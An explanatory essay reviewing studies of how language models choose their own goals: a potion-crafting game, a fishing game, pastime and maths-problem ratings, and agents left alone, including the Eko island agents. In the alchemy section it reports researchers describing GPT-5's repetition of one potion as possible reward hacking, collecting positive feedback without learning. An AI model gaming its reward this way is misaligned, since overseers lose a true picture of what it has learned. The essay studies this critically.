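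| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Repeated the previous potion | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Success during free choice | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
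| Success on the test | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Success on the two new potions | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Four of the six potions are easy ones that need two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them 67% of the time. The first row shows that people chose them 61% of the time, so they leaned slightly towards the harder potions, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 leaned strongly towards the easy ones.

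### One potion, over and over

Judging by its median scores, GPT-5 typically picked a single potion and made it correctly on all 144 trials. Since it succeeded from the first free trial, it must usually have found the recipe during practice and then kept using it. Its median test score was 0.17, or one recipe in six. Qwen3 behaved similarly but failed more often.

Molinaro, August and colleagues see signs of reward hacking here, meaning that the model collects positive feedback instead of learning. The term seems a little harsh, since the prompt introduces a game "where you create potions by combining ingredients", and GPT-5 created a potion every time. It was not asked to learn the other recipes, but most of the students tried to learn them without being asked.

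Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but rarely made a potion, with a median success rate of zero. A player who tried a new sequence each time would solve any potion within 24 attempts, so Claude must have been repeating sequences that had already failed, even though its prompt listed the failures. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. This also explains why its average share of two-ingredient potions is close to the human share. In most runs the share was close to either 0 or 1, presumably depending on how many ingredients the first potion needed, and the average happened to be near 0.62.

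None of the other models favoured the first option so consistently. With the potions numbered from 0, players' favourites would average position 2.5 if position had no effect on their choices. GPT-5's average was 2.4, while Qwen3's was 3.6, towards the end of the list. The averages for Gemini and Centaur were nearer the start, at 1.7 and 1.2, compared with 2.1 for people.

Gemini came closest to matching people. On four of the nine measures in the study, including its repetition rate and its share of two-ingredient potions, neither its typical score nor the spread of its scores differed significantly from people's. Like some of the students, it repeatedly went through all six potions in a fixed order, as if to practise them. But it learned the six recipes almost perfectly, which most students didn't.

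### Less variety between runs than between people

In 2024, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues had sorted the students into four groups by how they played:

| Group | Students | Success during free choice | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched often and learned little | 39 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Learned efficiently and used the connections between recipes | 75 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Struggled with four-ingredient potions but kept choosing them | 53 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
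| Stuck to a few potions they could make | 8 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

GPT-5 most resembles the last group because it scored high while it could choose and much lower on the test. Only about one student in 20 played this way, eight in all, and even they usually learned more than one recipe.

One would expect 50 runs of GPT-5 to be more alike than 175 students, since every run uses the same model. How much a model's runs varied depended on the measure. The standard deviation of the repetition rate was 0.18 among people and between 0.08 and 0.13 for every model except Gemini, whose runs varied slightly more than people did. On the test, however, Gemini's standard deviation was 0.03, compared with 0.32 for people. Qwen3's success rate varied more than people's, but this could reflect how soon each run found a recipe to repeat.

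Molinaro, August and colleagues also combined the measures and found the nearest person to each student and to each run of a model. The runs were further from their nearest person than the students were from theirs. If researchers use language models in place of human participants, the simulated population could therefore get the average right and still leave out most of the ways people differ. Similarly, a hundred autotelic agents that get their goals from the same model may all neglect the same things.

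### Reasoning, personas and randomness

The models had to answer immediately in the main experiment, so the researchers also prompted three of them to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. In another version, they told the same models to act as a university student earning course credit in a psychology study. The table shows the effect on entropy, which was 1.67 for people:

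| Model | Main version | Step-by-step reasoning | Student persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3 the most, doubling its test score to 0.38. With reasoning, GPT-5 became even more repetitive. Gemini spread its choices as evenly as people did, but it now repeated a potion only 30% of the time, which was further from the human rate than before. With the persona, Gemini went through the full set of potions in order about ten times per run, compared with about twice for people. The persona had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Qwen3.

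Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. At the usual setting of 1, Centaur's choices were fairly varied. At 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, the entropy of Centaur's choices fell from 1.41 to 0.01. Most of their variety was therefore random noise. Gemini's entropy only fell to 1.30, so its switching doesn't depend on randomness in the same way.

A model that sees every earlier trial also has a better memory than a student. The researchers limited what the models saw to as few as the last 12 trials, which made most models less successful but hardly changed which goals they chose.

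Finally, they had GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a computer, play the game on a reconstruction of the students' website. This is a useful check because the website's instructions included a line saying players were welcome to repeat a potion or pick a different one, which the text version's prompt lacked. GPT-5.4 still repeated its previous potion 84% of the time, whether or not the potion had worked, with an entropy of 0.30. Its median success rate was zero. Some of those failures could come from trouble reading the screen, so the experiment is better evidence about its repetition than about its ability to learn.

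### Potions, acrobatics and daxes

If human writing influences goal choice through the meaning of words, changing the words should change the choices. Molinaro, August and colleagues kept the structure of the game and rewrote it twice. In one version, the player performs acrobatic moves made up of actions such as "arch" and "tuck". In the other, potions become "daxes", ingredients become "blickets", and each has an invented name such as "wub" or "toma". The repetition rates barely moved:

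| Model | Potions | Acrobatics | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Centaur | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 evidently stuck to one potion for some reason other than what it had read about potions. But the wording affected how well some models played. Claude's success rate was 0.45 when the game was worded in terms of acrobatics, compared with 0.07 for potions and 0.17 for invented words.

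LMA3's recipes and Voyager's pickaxes need a test close to this one, because nobody replaced the familiar names in those systems. But this result doesn't carry over to them. Players can't work out a potion's recipe, or whether it is worth making, from its colour, so using invented names removed very little information. They can infer much more from names like "knife" and "iron ore".

The models' habits could still come from people in another way. The instructions stayed in plain English, so a model could recognise the game as a puzzle with right and wrong answers, and training that rewards right answers might teach it to repeat one after finding it. A model may also repeat a potion because it tends to continue patterns, and a prompt listing 50 trials with the same potion is a strong pattern. Shortening the record to the last 12 trials doesn't rule this out, since those would show the same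 potion too. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the model an invented record in which the player keeps switching potions.

### A fishing game

The researchers also wanted to know whether the differences would appear in an unrelated task. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) had studied how people stick to a goal when better ones come along, and linked this to the vmPFC, a region at the front of the brain. In that study's game, the player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish. Each round offers a different amount of each animal, but a net holds only one kind, so switching means losing whatever is already in it. People tend to keep filling a net long after they should have switched.

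The main measure is the indifference point, which is how much a player has to gain by switching before they are as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would have an indifference point of 0, and a positive number means too much persistence. The results come from 40 runs per model:

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference point | 3.17 | 2.49 | 4.55 | 2.67 | −1.68 |
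| Nets filled | 38.6 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 20.1 |
| Picked the best alternative when switching | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Claude switched animals in only ten of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers couldn't calculate an indifference point for it. The order of the offers changed every round, so Claude wasn't just picking the first one. Gemini again came closest to people, but it may have seen Holton and colleagues' public data in training. Centaur gave up too easily, which is odd for a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments.

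Fishing is a weaker test of goal choice than alchemy, because its prompt tells the player to score as many points as possible. The player chooses only how to do that.

### Choosing from six potions and choosing a goal

Limiting the game to six potions makes the choices easy to count, but people often invent their own goals, as Molinaro, Colas and colleagues acknowledge. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) studied games that people had made up, such as ball-throwing games, by translating them into short programs that award points. A model built on these programs produced new games that human judges couldn't tell from people's, as long as the new games were of the same general kinds. The alchemy game can't test that sort of inventiveness, and a model that chooses badly from a list might still invent good goals, or the reverse. The students who played the alchemy game were also fairly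 uniform, with an average age of 21, so the study probably understates how much people differ.

The alchemy game is also only loosely comparable to OMNI. OMNI's language model judges tasks for another agent, and its prompt includes the aim of learning many different skills. In the alchemy game, the models were given no such aim and had to choose for themselves. If asked, GPT-5 might well call a potion boring once a player has made it 50 times. Molinaro, August and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asked the models to learn as many recipes as possible, which would have shown whether one added sentence was enough to stop the repetition. Their results give good reason to doubt that a model choosing its own goals will choose as people do, but they don't show that OMNI's model fails at the narrower job of judging tasks.

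Choosing goals as people do is also not always the right standard. Molinaro, August and colleagues point out that people hold on to goals for too long in the fishing game, and that an agent copying them would only lose points. They see a danger in using a model to choose goals without knowing how its choices differ from people's. For an agent that is supposed to learn skills, Gemini would have been a better guide to the six potions than the average student. GPT-5 would have been a much worse one, and its 87% success rate during free choice would not have revealed the problem.

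## Pastimes and mathematics problems: human and model interests compared

The alchemy game gave players six goals to choose from. Outside such games, people usually have to think of their own goals, even when they only want to pass the time. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared pastimes invented by people with those invented by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Another team had people and twelve language models rate how interesting they found mathematics problems.

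Both experiments bear on whether a language model's sense of interest is like ours. It could be like ours in that its answers match the average person's, or in that they vary as much as people's do. The quality of its proposals is a separate question, because they may be good or bad whether or not they resemble anyone's. A model that does well in one of these respects can do badly in the others.

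### Passing the time in a furnished room

Lu and colleagues showed 176 people a list of things in a living room and told them to imagine being there and using the items to pass the time. Each person had to come up with at least three ideas and, for each one, write down a name, the objects needed, the set-up, the goal and a way of keeping score. Together they produced 575 usable ideas.

Each participant got one of four versions of the room. The list had either all 32 objects or only 25, with the dice, the basketball and five other entertaining items removed. It also included either a person or a mannequin, which can't join in.

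The participants first filled in questionnaires about their values and thinking style. Three scales measured openness to change versus a preference for tradition and security, self-interest versus concern for others, and intuitive versus systematic thinking.

GPT-4o did the same exercise with two kinds of prompt. The raw prompt contained only the task. The matched prompt added one participant's questionnaire results, so that each person had a counterpart. A program then grouped all the ideas by theme:

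| Share of ideas | People | GPT-4o, raw prompt | GPT-4o, matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities and relaxation | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Involving another person, when one was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

"Mental and artistic" activities such as writing and music made up 74% of the model's ideas from the matched prompt. People proposed a more even mix. When they had company, 83% thought of at least one thing to do together, such as a pillow fight or a guessing game.

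Giving GPT-4o the questionnaire results didn't make its ideas more human, and a slightly smaller share of them involved another person. Among people, those whose values were more open to change proposed ideas that others found more novel and more fun. Systematic thinkers had more entertaining ideas when the room had fewer objects, and intuitive thinkers when it had more.

Lu and colleagues conclude that describing values in a prompt is no substitute for having them. But they compare averages for people and GPT-4o, which can't settle the matter. GPT-4o might propose too much music overall and still propose bolder things for an adventurous person than for a cautious one. One could test this by checking whether the profiles predict differences among the model's ideas, as they do among people's.

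Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4o's preferences. It has no body and no need for company, so it may suggest writing a poem before it suggests lying down. Training on human feedback may also play a part, since few raters would be impressed by a suggestion to tidy up. They tested only GPT-4o, so their results fit both explanations. A model without such training would also have no body, so if it proposed naps and tidying as often as people do, the feedback would be the more likely cause.

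### More fun to read about

Another 75 people rated the ideas from 0 to 10 without knowing where they came from. They found GPT-4o's ideas more novel, more fun, more mentally demanding and less physical than people's ideas.

The lead in fun is small. Assuming that the statistical test compared the average score of each idea, its results imply that a random GPT-4o idea beat a random human one about 57% of the time on fun and 64% on novelty. (If the test used individual ratings, the lead was smaller still.)

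Part of the lead may also come from how Lu and colleagues picked the ideas. The raters saw all 575 human ideas, but only the first idea that GPT-4o produced for each profile. People had to think of three pastimes before they could leave, and may well have been running out of ideas by the third. The raters saw no ideas from the raw prompt, so the result applies only to the matched prompt.

The raters only read descriptions of the pastimes. A pillow fight is more fun to have than to read about, while an inventive scoring system for kalimba music may be more fun to read about than to use. Also, no one was asked to suggest original pastimes, and lying on the sofa is a good way to pass the time even if it would score low for novelty.

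Suppose a designer uses GPT-4o to propose goals for an agent. Each proposal looks good by itself, but the set has almost no household tasks in it. A filter that scores proposals for fun and novelty, two of the criteria in OMNI-EPIC's prompt, would pass most of them without revealing the gap. The gap hardly matters for an agent in a video game, but it would be a serious defect in a household robot, because the missing tasks are most of what people want such a robot to do. The designer could ask for more housework, but would first have to notice the gap, which is easier with a few hundred human answers for comparison.

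### Average ratings of mathematics problems

The mathematics experiment began with judging, which is a different skill from inventing. One group of raters was made up of crowdworkers who had studied some mathematics at college and liked the subject. Each thought about ten problems for at least a minute apiece, then rated how interesting and how challenging each one was.

The researchers used eight problems, mostly from American school competitions, and an altered version of each. In one, Lucius counts backward from 100 by sevens, and the solver has to find his tenth number, or his fifth in the easier version. The researchers also included two controls, a hard system of equations and the sum 28 + 13, which should be uninteresting to everyone.

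The twelve models came from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen, and the newest was GPT-5. They got almost the same instructions as the crowdworkers and rated each problem many times on a scale from 0 to 100.

To compare averages, the researchers used R², the square of the correlation between two sets of ratings. It is 1 if one group's average ratings predict the other's perfectly, and 0 if they don't predict them at all. Even human raters didn't agree perfectly with each other. When the researchers repeatedly split them into random halves, the R² between the halves averaged 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87. Many of the models broadly agreed with people's averages.

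That is encouraging, but 18 problems is a small sample. Including the sum 28 + 13 also makes agreement easier, because any person or model that ranks it last agrees with everyone else on that problem. R² ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rated every problem 20 points too high would still get the same R².

### How much people disagree

To see whether the models' ratings varied as people's did, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of ratings has to move to turn into another. For two sets of n ratings, sort each from lowest to highest, pair them off and average the differences:

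W = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and two invented models rate it three times each:

| Rater | Ratings | Average | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | – |
| Model A | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 40, 70, 100 | 70 | 20 |

Model A gets the average exactly right but doesn't reproduce the disagreement. Model B does reproduce it, but its ratings are too high. Both models have the same distance, so a large distance indicates an error but not which of these two kinds it is.

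Two random halves of the human raters differed by 9.5 points on average. The models differed from people by 17.5 points (DeepSeek R1) to 22 points when their answers had little randomness, and GPT-5 differed by 21.5. So a typical model was about twice as far from people as the two halves were from each other.

Mixing the ratings of several models brought them much closer to people's ratings. A mix of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 came within 9.1 points, about as close as the two halves of the human group were to each other. Mixing GPT-5 with o3, which have similar habits, left a distance of 20.6 points. Because the researchers had tried many combinations, the best one could have done well by chance, so they also chose a mix using some of the problems and tested it on the rest. The distance stayed at about 9.1 points but the best combination changed, so the improvement seems to come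 from mixing models rather than from any particular combination.

A mixture of models can match how much people disagree about each problem without matching any individual's preferences. Someone who loves counting problems and hates geometry rates the first high and the second low. Mixing a model that tends to give high ratings with one that tends to give low ratings produces both high and low ratings for each kind of problem, but doesn't reproduce that person's preference. The distance doesn't capture this difference because it is calculated one problem at a time.

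The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also varied much less than people's. The experiment's other group, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, rated the importance of eleven possible reasons, such as a surprising result or an elegant solution. For every reason, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". The researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, and most models gave only one or two different answers to each question. Two of the Mistral models came much closer to the competitors in how much their answers varied.

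A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of reports written by automated research systems. GPT-5.5's verdict matched an individual's 68% of the time, whereas two people who had judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time. A judge could get almost the same numbers by always siding with the majority, so they don't show that the model is a better judge than the experts. Suppose that for every pair, 70% of experts prefer one report. Two experts then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a judge that always sides with the majority, and never with the minority, agrees with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time.

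The experiment covered only ten pairs, and the 68% has a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. It also concerned the reports' quality rather than how interesting they were. But it illustrates why a model can match the average well and still completely fail to reproduce disagreement.

How much this matters depends on how much people's interests differ. *What makes a theorem interesting?* gives some evidence that they don't differ much in professional mathematics. The paper uses measurable features of theorems, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement, to predict which ones mathematicians single out by listing them among a file's main results, putting them on a list of famous theorems, or naming them. One set of feature weights shared across these practices kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance predictive power of weights fitted to each practice separately. Individual authors had their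 own stable tastes, but these were small by comparison.

If that holds more widely, a model that matches the average has learned most of what there is to learn. But whole communities produce lists and names, and their choices have already averaged out many of their members' differences. The authors' tastes are better evidence, but the authors chose the same profession and write for the same readers, so they have more in common than the 176 people in the living room did.

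### Interesting or just hard?

The models' interest ratings closely followed their own difficulty ratings. With the more random setting, the R² between the two was 0.96 for o3, 0.90 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.86 for GPT-5, but lower for some others, including Llama 4 Scout (0.62) and Mistral 7B (0.41).

o3's ratings of interest add almost nothing to its ratings of difficulty, with an R² of 0.96 between the two. Preferring harder problems is reasonable, and most people who like mathematics would rather do a competition problem than add 28 and 13. But a designer who asked o3 for interesting goals would mostly get hard ones, and would need something like OMNI's measure of learning progress to rule out those too hard for the agent.

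The Olympiad competitors gave quite different reasons when they explained their ratings of particular problems. They most often chose a simple and elegant statement, an elegant solution, and a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques. The list of reasons didn't include difficulty, so their choices don't show that they were indifferent to it. But the choices suggest that they would tell an ugly hard problem from a beautiful one, which a judge that goes by difficulty alone can't do.

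Four of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote more about the competition problems that they later called interesting. The researchers think the length of the reasoning might be a sign of interest, but it probably reflects difficulty, since these models treat the two as nearly the same thing. The pattern disappeared for the Olympiad problems, which are all hard.

### Writing good problems

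The researchers then had three of the twelve models write 30 problems each. They chose the three to cover the range of how closely the models' ratings matched people's. Mistral 7B was the closest, Qwen's 235B reasoning model was in the middle, and o3 was the furthest away. The researchers discarded 12 of the 90 problems, all by Mistral 7B, because they contradicted themselves, had no correct answer or were otherwise invalid.

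New raters judged 24 of the remaining problems without knowing that models had written them. The average ratings out of 100 were 59 for Mistral 7B, 62 for o3 and 63 for Qwen, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Qwen wrote both the highest-rated problem and the lowest-rated one. The highest-rated (83 points) was to count the four-digit numbers that are "balanced", meaning that the first and third digits add up to the same total as the second and fourth. The lowest-rated (44 points) was to find the fifteenth number whose digits add up to 10.

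The model whose ratings were most like people's was the worst at writing valid problems, and no better than the others at writing interesting ones. The model whose ratings were least like people's did as well as any. The batches contained no problems by human authors, so it's hard to know how good a score of 62 is. But people found many of the problems interesting, and GPT-4o's unusual ideas in the living room also got good ratings.

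The models' ratings of model-written problems matched people's ratings poorly, which is a difficulty for a designer who has a model write the goals and then has a model pick the best. A model's agreement with people about human-written problems didn't predict its agreement about model-written ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came closest to people's ratings of the model-written problems, with a correlation of only 0.34. With 24 problems, that isn't reliably different from zero. Model-written problems also tend to differ in content from human-written ones. When the researchers turned several hundred problems into vectors and plotted them, the two kinds clustered in different regions.

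In LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC, models also judged what models had written. If the same weakness applies there, testing the judge on human-written tasks would have made the judge seem more reliable than it was.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* points to a similar difficulty. Its judge, an older open model called Qwen2.5-32B, was reasonably good at broad distinctions. Given two theorems from the same branch of mathematics, only one of which a library listed as a main result, the judge rated the listed one higher about 76% of the time. It was harder to pick out a real theorem from dull variants that another model had written, for example by weakening the theorem or restricting it to a special case. The judge succeeded in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random guess. An agent that generates its own goals constantly faces the harder task, because many of its candidates are slight variations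 on something it has already done.

### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o and the twelve models in the mathematics experiment are all more than a year old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with newer models. A better model would surely write fewer invalid problems. It might also suggest more activities involving another person, if only because developers have had time to notice the omission.

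It is unclear whether a stronger model's interests would be closer to people's. Among the twelve models, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, came closest to people's ratings of interest, and o3, a much stronger one, was furthest away. GPT-5's ratings of difficulty were 29 points from people's, the largest gap of any model in that comparison, while two halves of the human raters differed by only 9. A model that solves every problem easily may be poor at judging what people find hard. If it also rates hard problems as more interesting, its ratings of interest could move further from people's as it improves. The alchemy game gives no reason to expect a quick change either, since GPT-5.4 was still far more repetitive than people in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*.

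## Agents left running without a task

GPT-4o only described its pastimes, because it had no way to act on them. In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave agents some means of acting, assigned no task and recorded what happened. One group of agents could only write to a memory and message a person, another agent had a folder of files, and the last group had bodies on a simulated island.

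### Ten cycles with a notebook

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six commercial models in a continuous loop, three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself, and the program restarted it with that note and everything it had written before. The agent could store and search memories, and it could message a human operator, who answered briefly and didn't start conversations. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

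Szeider found three patterns in the 18 runs:

| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent chose ant colonies as its subject and invented a routing algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid. It wrote a Python program to test the idea but had no way to run it, so it worked through the program in text and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its own notes instead, then analysed why the prediction had failed. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its owners replace every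 plank, and went on to theories of consciousness.

Three runs per model is very few, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random, any given model would get three matching labels only about 9% of the time, yet three of the six models did here. Szeider also set the models to answer with little randomness, which should make runs more alike, although Grok had the lowest setting and varied the most. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the Grok run labeled as a project built a framework for simulating emotions, which could as easily be labeled self-study.

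Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for these patterns. The set-up probably contributed too, since an agent with only a notebook and an operator has little to study except itself. The prompt also told the agent that it "exists in cycles" and keeps memories between them, which probably encouraged it to philosophise. The operator had some influence as well. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic.

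### A folder of files

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) had to propose a task for itself at the start of each run, unless a user had given it one. It used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could run code and read, write and list files. It could also save notes to a file that lasted from one run to the next.

Over several runs without a user, the agent built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs to detect perfect numbers and square numbers. These resemble exercises from a beginner's programming course. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the training data, where such tasks are common.

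The agent also repeated tasks, usually because its notes were incomplete. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task again in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to write down the task, what it had done and how it had turned out. A user could steer it towards something newer, but only for one run, because the agent didn't save the user's comments.

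According to Nachkov and colleagues, the implementation or system prompt of such an agent always constrains its goals, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". They hope at most for an agent whose behaviour looks unbounded from outside. The claim can hardly be false, since "implementation" covers the model, its training, its tools and its memory. It is more useful to ask how much the prompt contributes, and in this experiment it contributed a lot. The agent didn't look around the folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and when it did, it often got stuck reading the same files. But these observations come without counts and from one small model. A stronger model might depend less on the wording.

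### Thirty hours on an island

Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT tested stronger models in 2026, in *Is this machine playing?*. Their agent, Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant with a body in a simulated world and a folder of text files for memory. In the main experiment, 13 copies of Eko ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each, alone on separate copies of the same island.

The island has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point is a column called the Spire. Eko receives a text list of every object's name, position, size and colour, but no images. Its six commands are move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The designers also included a hidden rule that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough. There is no score or way to win.

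Every hour, the program ended the assistant's session and reset the island, so any tower or drawing disappeared. Only the folder survived, which contained two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. Five minutes before each reset, the program reminded Eko to update them, and at the start of the next hour Eko received the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each event.

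The folder also held a file called SOUL.md, in which the researchers described Eko's disposition. They wrote "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily", added that Eko loves exploring and learning new things, and gave it permission to swear. Eko was not allowed to edit this file.

The resets and reminders managed memory and also helped keep the agents active. When the researchers let a session run on, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Claude also kept ending its turn to wait for a user, and each time a program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The paper concludes that Eko "did not simply wait", which is true of the whole system, but Claude by itself would have stopped many times.

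### Towers, hearts and constellations

The record of agent 9 gives a good idea of what happened:

| Hour | Activity |
|---|---|
| 2 | Climbs the Spire by standing on the rock and some cubes, after failing in hour 1 |
| 3 | Finds out that throwing the rock makes new cubes |
| 4 | Spells its name with 31 cubes |
| 5 | Throws the ring into the ocean by accident and builds a heart in its memory |
| 10 | Plays basketball with the ring as a hoop |
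| 11 | Sets up ten cubes as bowling pins and throws the rock at them |
| 13 | Tests whether a throw goes higher in mid-jump |
| 15–30 | Lays out a new pattern every hour, including a sundial, a star, Orion and the Southern Cross |

Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, some within a few hours and one only in the last hour. Four built a tower of at least ten cubes. Agent 12 drew on the ground almost the whole time, and at the start of each session it checked its list of earlier drawings to choose a shape it hadn't drawn yet. After drawing an anchor, it drew a sailboat to go with it. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle the monument by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground.

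The researchers argue that this behaviour has four features that theorists associate with play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the player readily changes or drops. They make no claim about whether Eko enjoys any of it. Their best evidence that the goals mattered for their own sake is a juggling record. Agent 10 celebrated 50 cycles with two cubes, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent withdrew the record, though nobody would have checked it, and did ten proper cycles in 30.7 seconds.

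### A discovery the designers had missed

The most impressive of the physics tests began with an error in a prediction. Agent 1 threw a cube straight up during a jump and expected it to reach a height of about 26. It reached 32. The agent guessed that a thrown object takes on some of the thrower's own speed, and saw that this could be tested by throwing on the way down, when the speed should count against the throw:

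| When the agent threw | Highest point of the cube |
|---|---|
| On the way up | 32.2 |
| Standing still | 19.6 |
| On the way down | 16.3 |

The result supported the guess, and so does the program behind the island. If d is the direction of the throw, s its speed (at most 10) and y the upward direction, the cube leaves with velocity:

v = s·d + 6y + 0.35 · v_body

If Eko is standing still and throws the cube upward at full strength, it therefore leaves at a speed of 10 + 6 = 16. It leaves at 19.5 if Eko is rising at a speed of 10, and at 12.5 if Eko is falling at that speed.

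Six of the 13 agents discovered this with a proper test. The researchers hadn't known about it, because an AI coding assistant had written the world's code from their description and added the last term without being asked. Some of Eko's science was weaker. One agent decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the island has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't alike.

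### Did they learn anything?

To find out, the researchers gave the 13 experienced agents four assigned goals, with one hour for each in a fresh copy of the island. They compared them with 13 new agents whose memory files were blank apart from the instructions:

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 62% built more than two; the best built 16 | 15% built more than two; the best built 6 |
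| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-cube towers, so any agent that builds a third must have made cubes with the rock. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as 8 of 13 agents against 2 of 13 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, though the other two differences are in the same direction.

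Both groups used the same model weights, so whatever the experienced agents had learned must have been in their files. The comparison doesn't show that choosing their own activities helped them learn it. To show that, the experiment would need a third group that spent 30 hours doing assigned practice or following an instruction to map out the island's physics. Those agents might have done better than the ones that spent half their time on constellations, but they might also have missed the mid-jump throw, since no one would have thought to assign it.

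### Erasing a technique, and a false belief

The researchers then picked three agents, removed every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's memory files, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on every goal.

Agent 2 lost what it knew about making cubes with the rock. It went from six towers to two, but its results on the other goals didn't change. Agent 1 lost the mid-jump throw, and its time to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it put more objects on the Spire than before, presumably because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower per object but more reliable.

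Agent 7 was one of the worst tower builders in its group, even though it knew the rock trick. It had wrongly written in its notes that the "place" command couldn't stack cubes reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. After the researchers deleted this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Two experienced agents had built towers of only four cubes in the tallest-tower test, fewer than any new agent, so a bad note can leave an agent worse off than having no experience.

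These edits test cause and effect more cleanly than the comparison between groups does, but they cover only three agents, which the researchers chose. The five runs repeat the test on one memory, so they don't show how often such edits would work on other agents.

False beliefs can also influence which goals an agent sets. Early on, agent 12 wrongly noted that jumping lifted it by only about two centimetres, and marked the note "verified". It later added that climbing was a dead end. The designers' template for the knowledge file defines "verified" as "tested, trust it", so the agent had little reason to check the note again. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours. This is probably part of why it drew so many pictures, since drawing is one of the few things to do at ground level. The researchers could check this by deleting the note and leaving the agent alone for another 30 hours.

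### Without the disposition file

An agent may explore because it reads every hour that it is curious and easily bored. To test this, the researchers ran five more Claude agents without SOUL.md and with the system prompt cut down to little more than the locations of the folder and the island. These agents also took up the usual mix of activities, and the appendix reports no clear difference in range.

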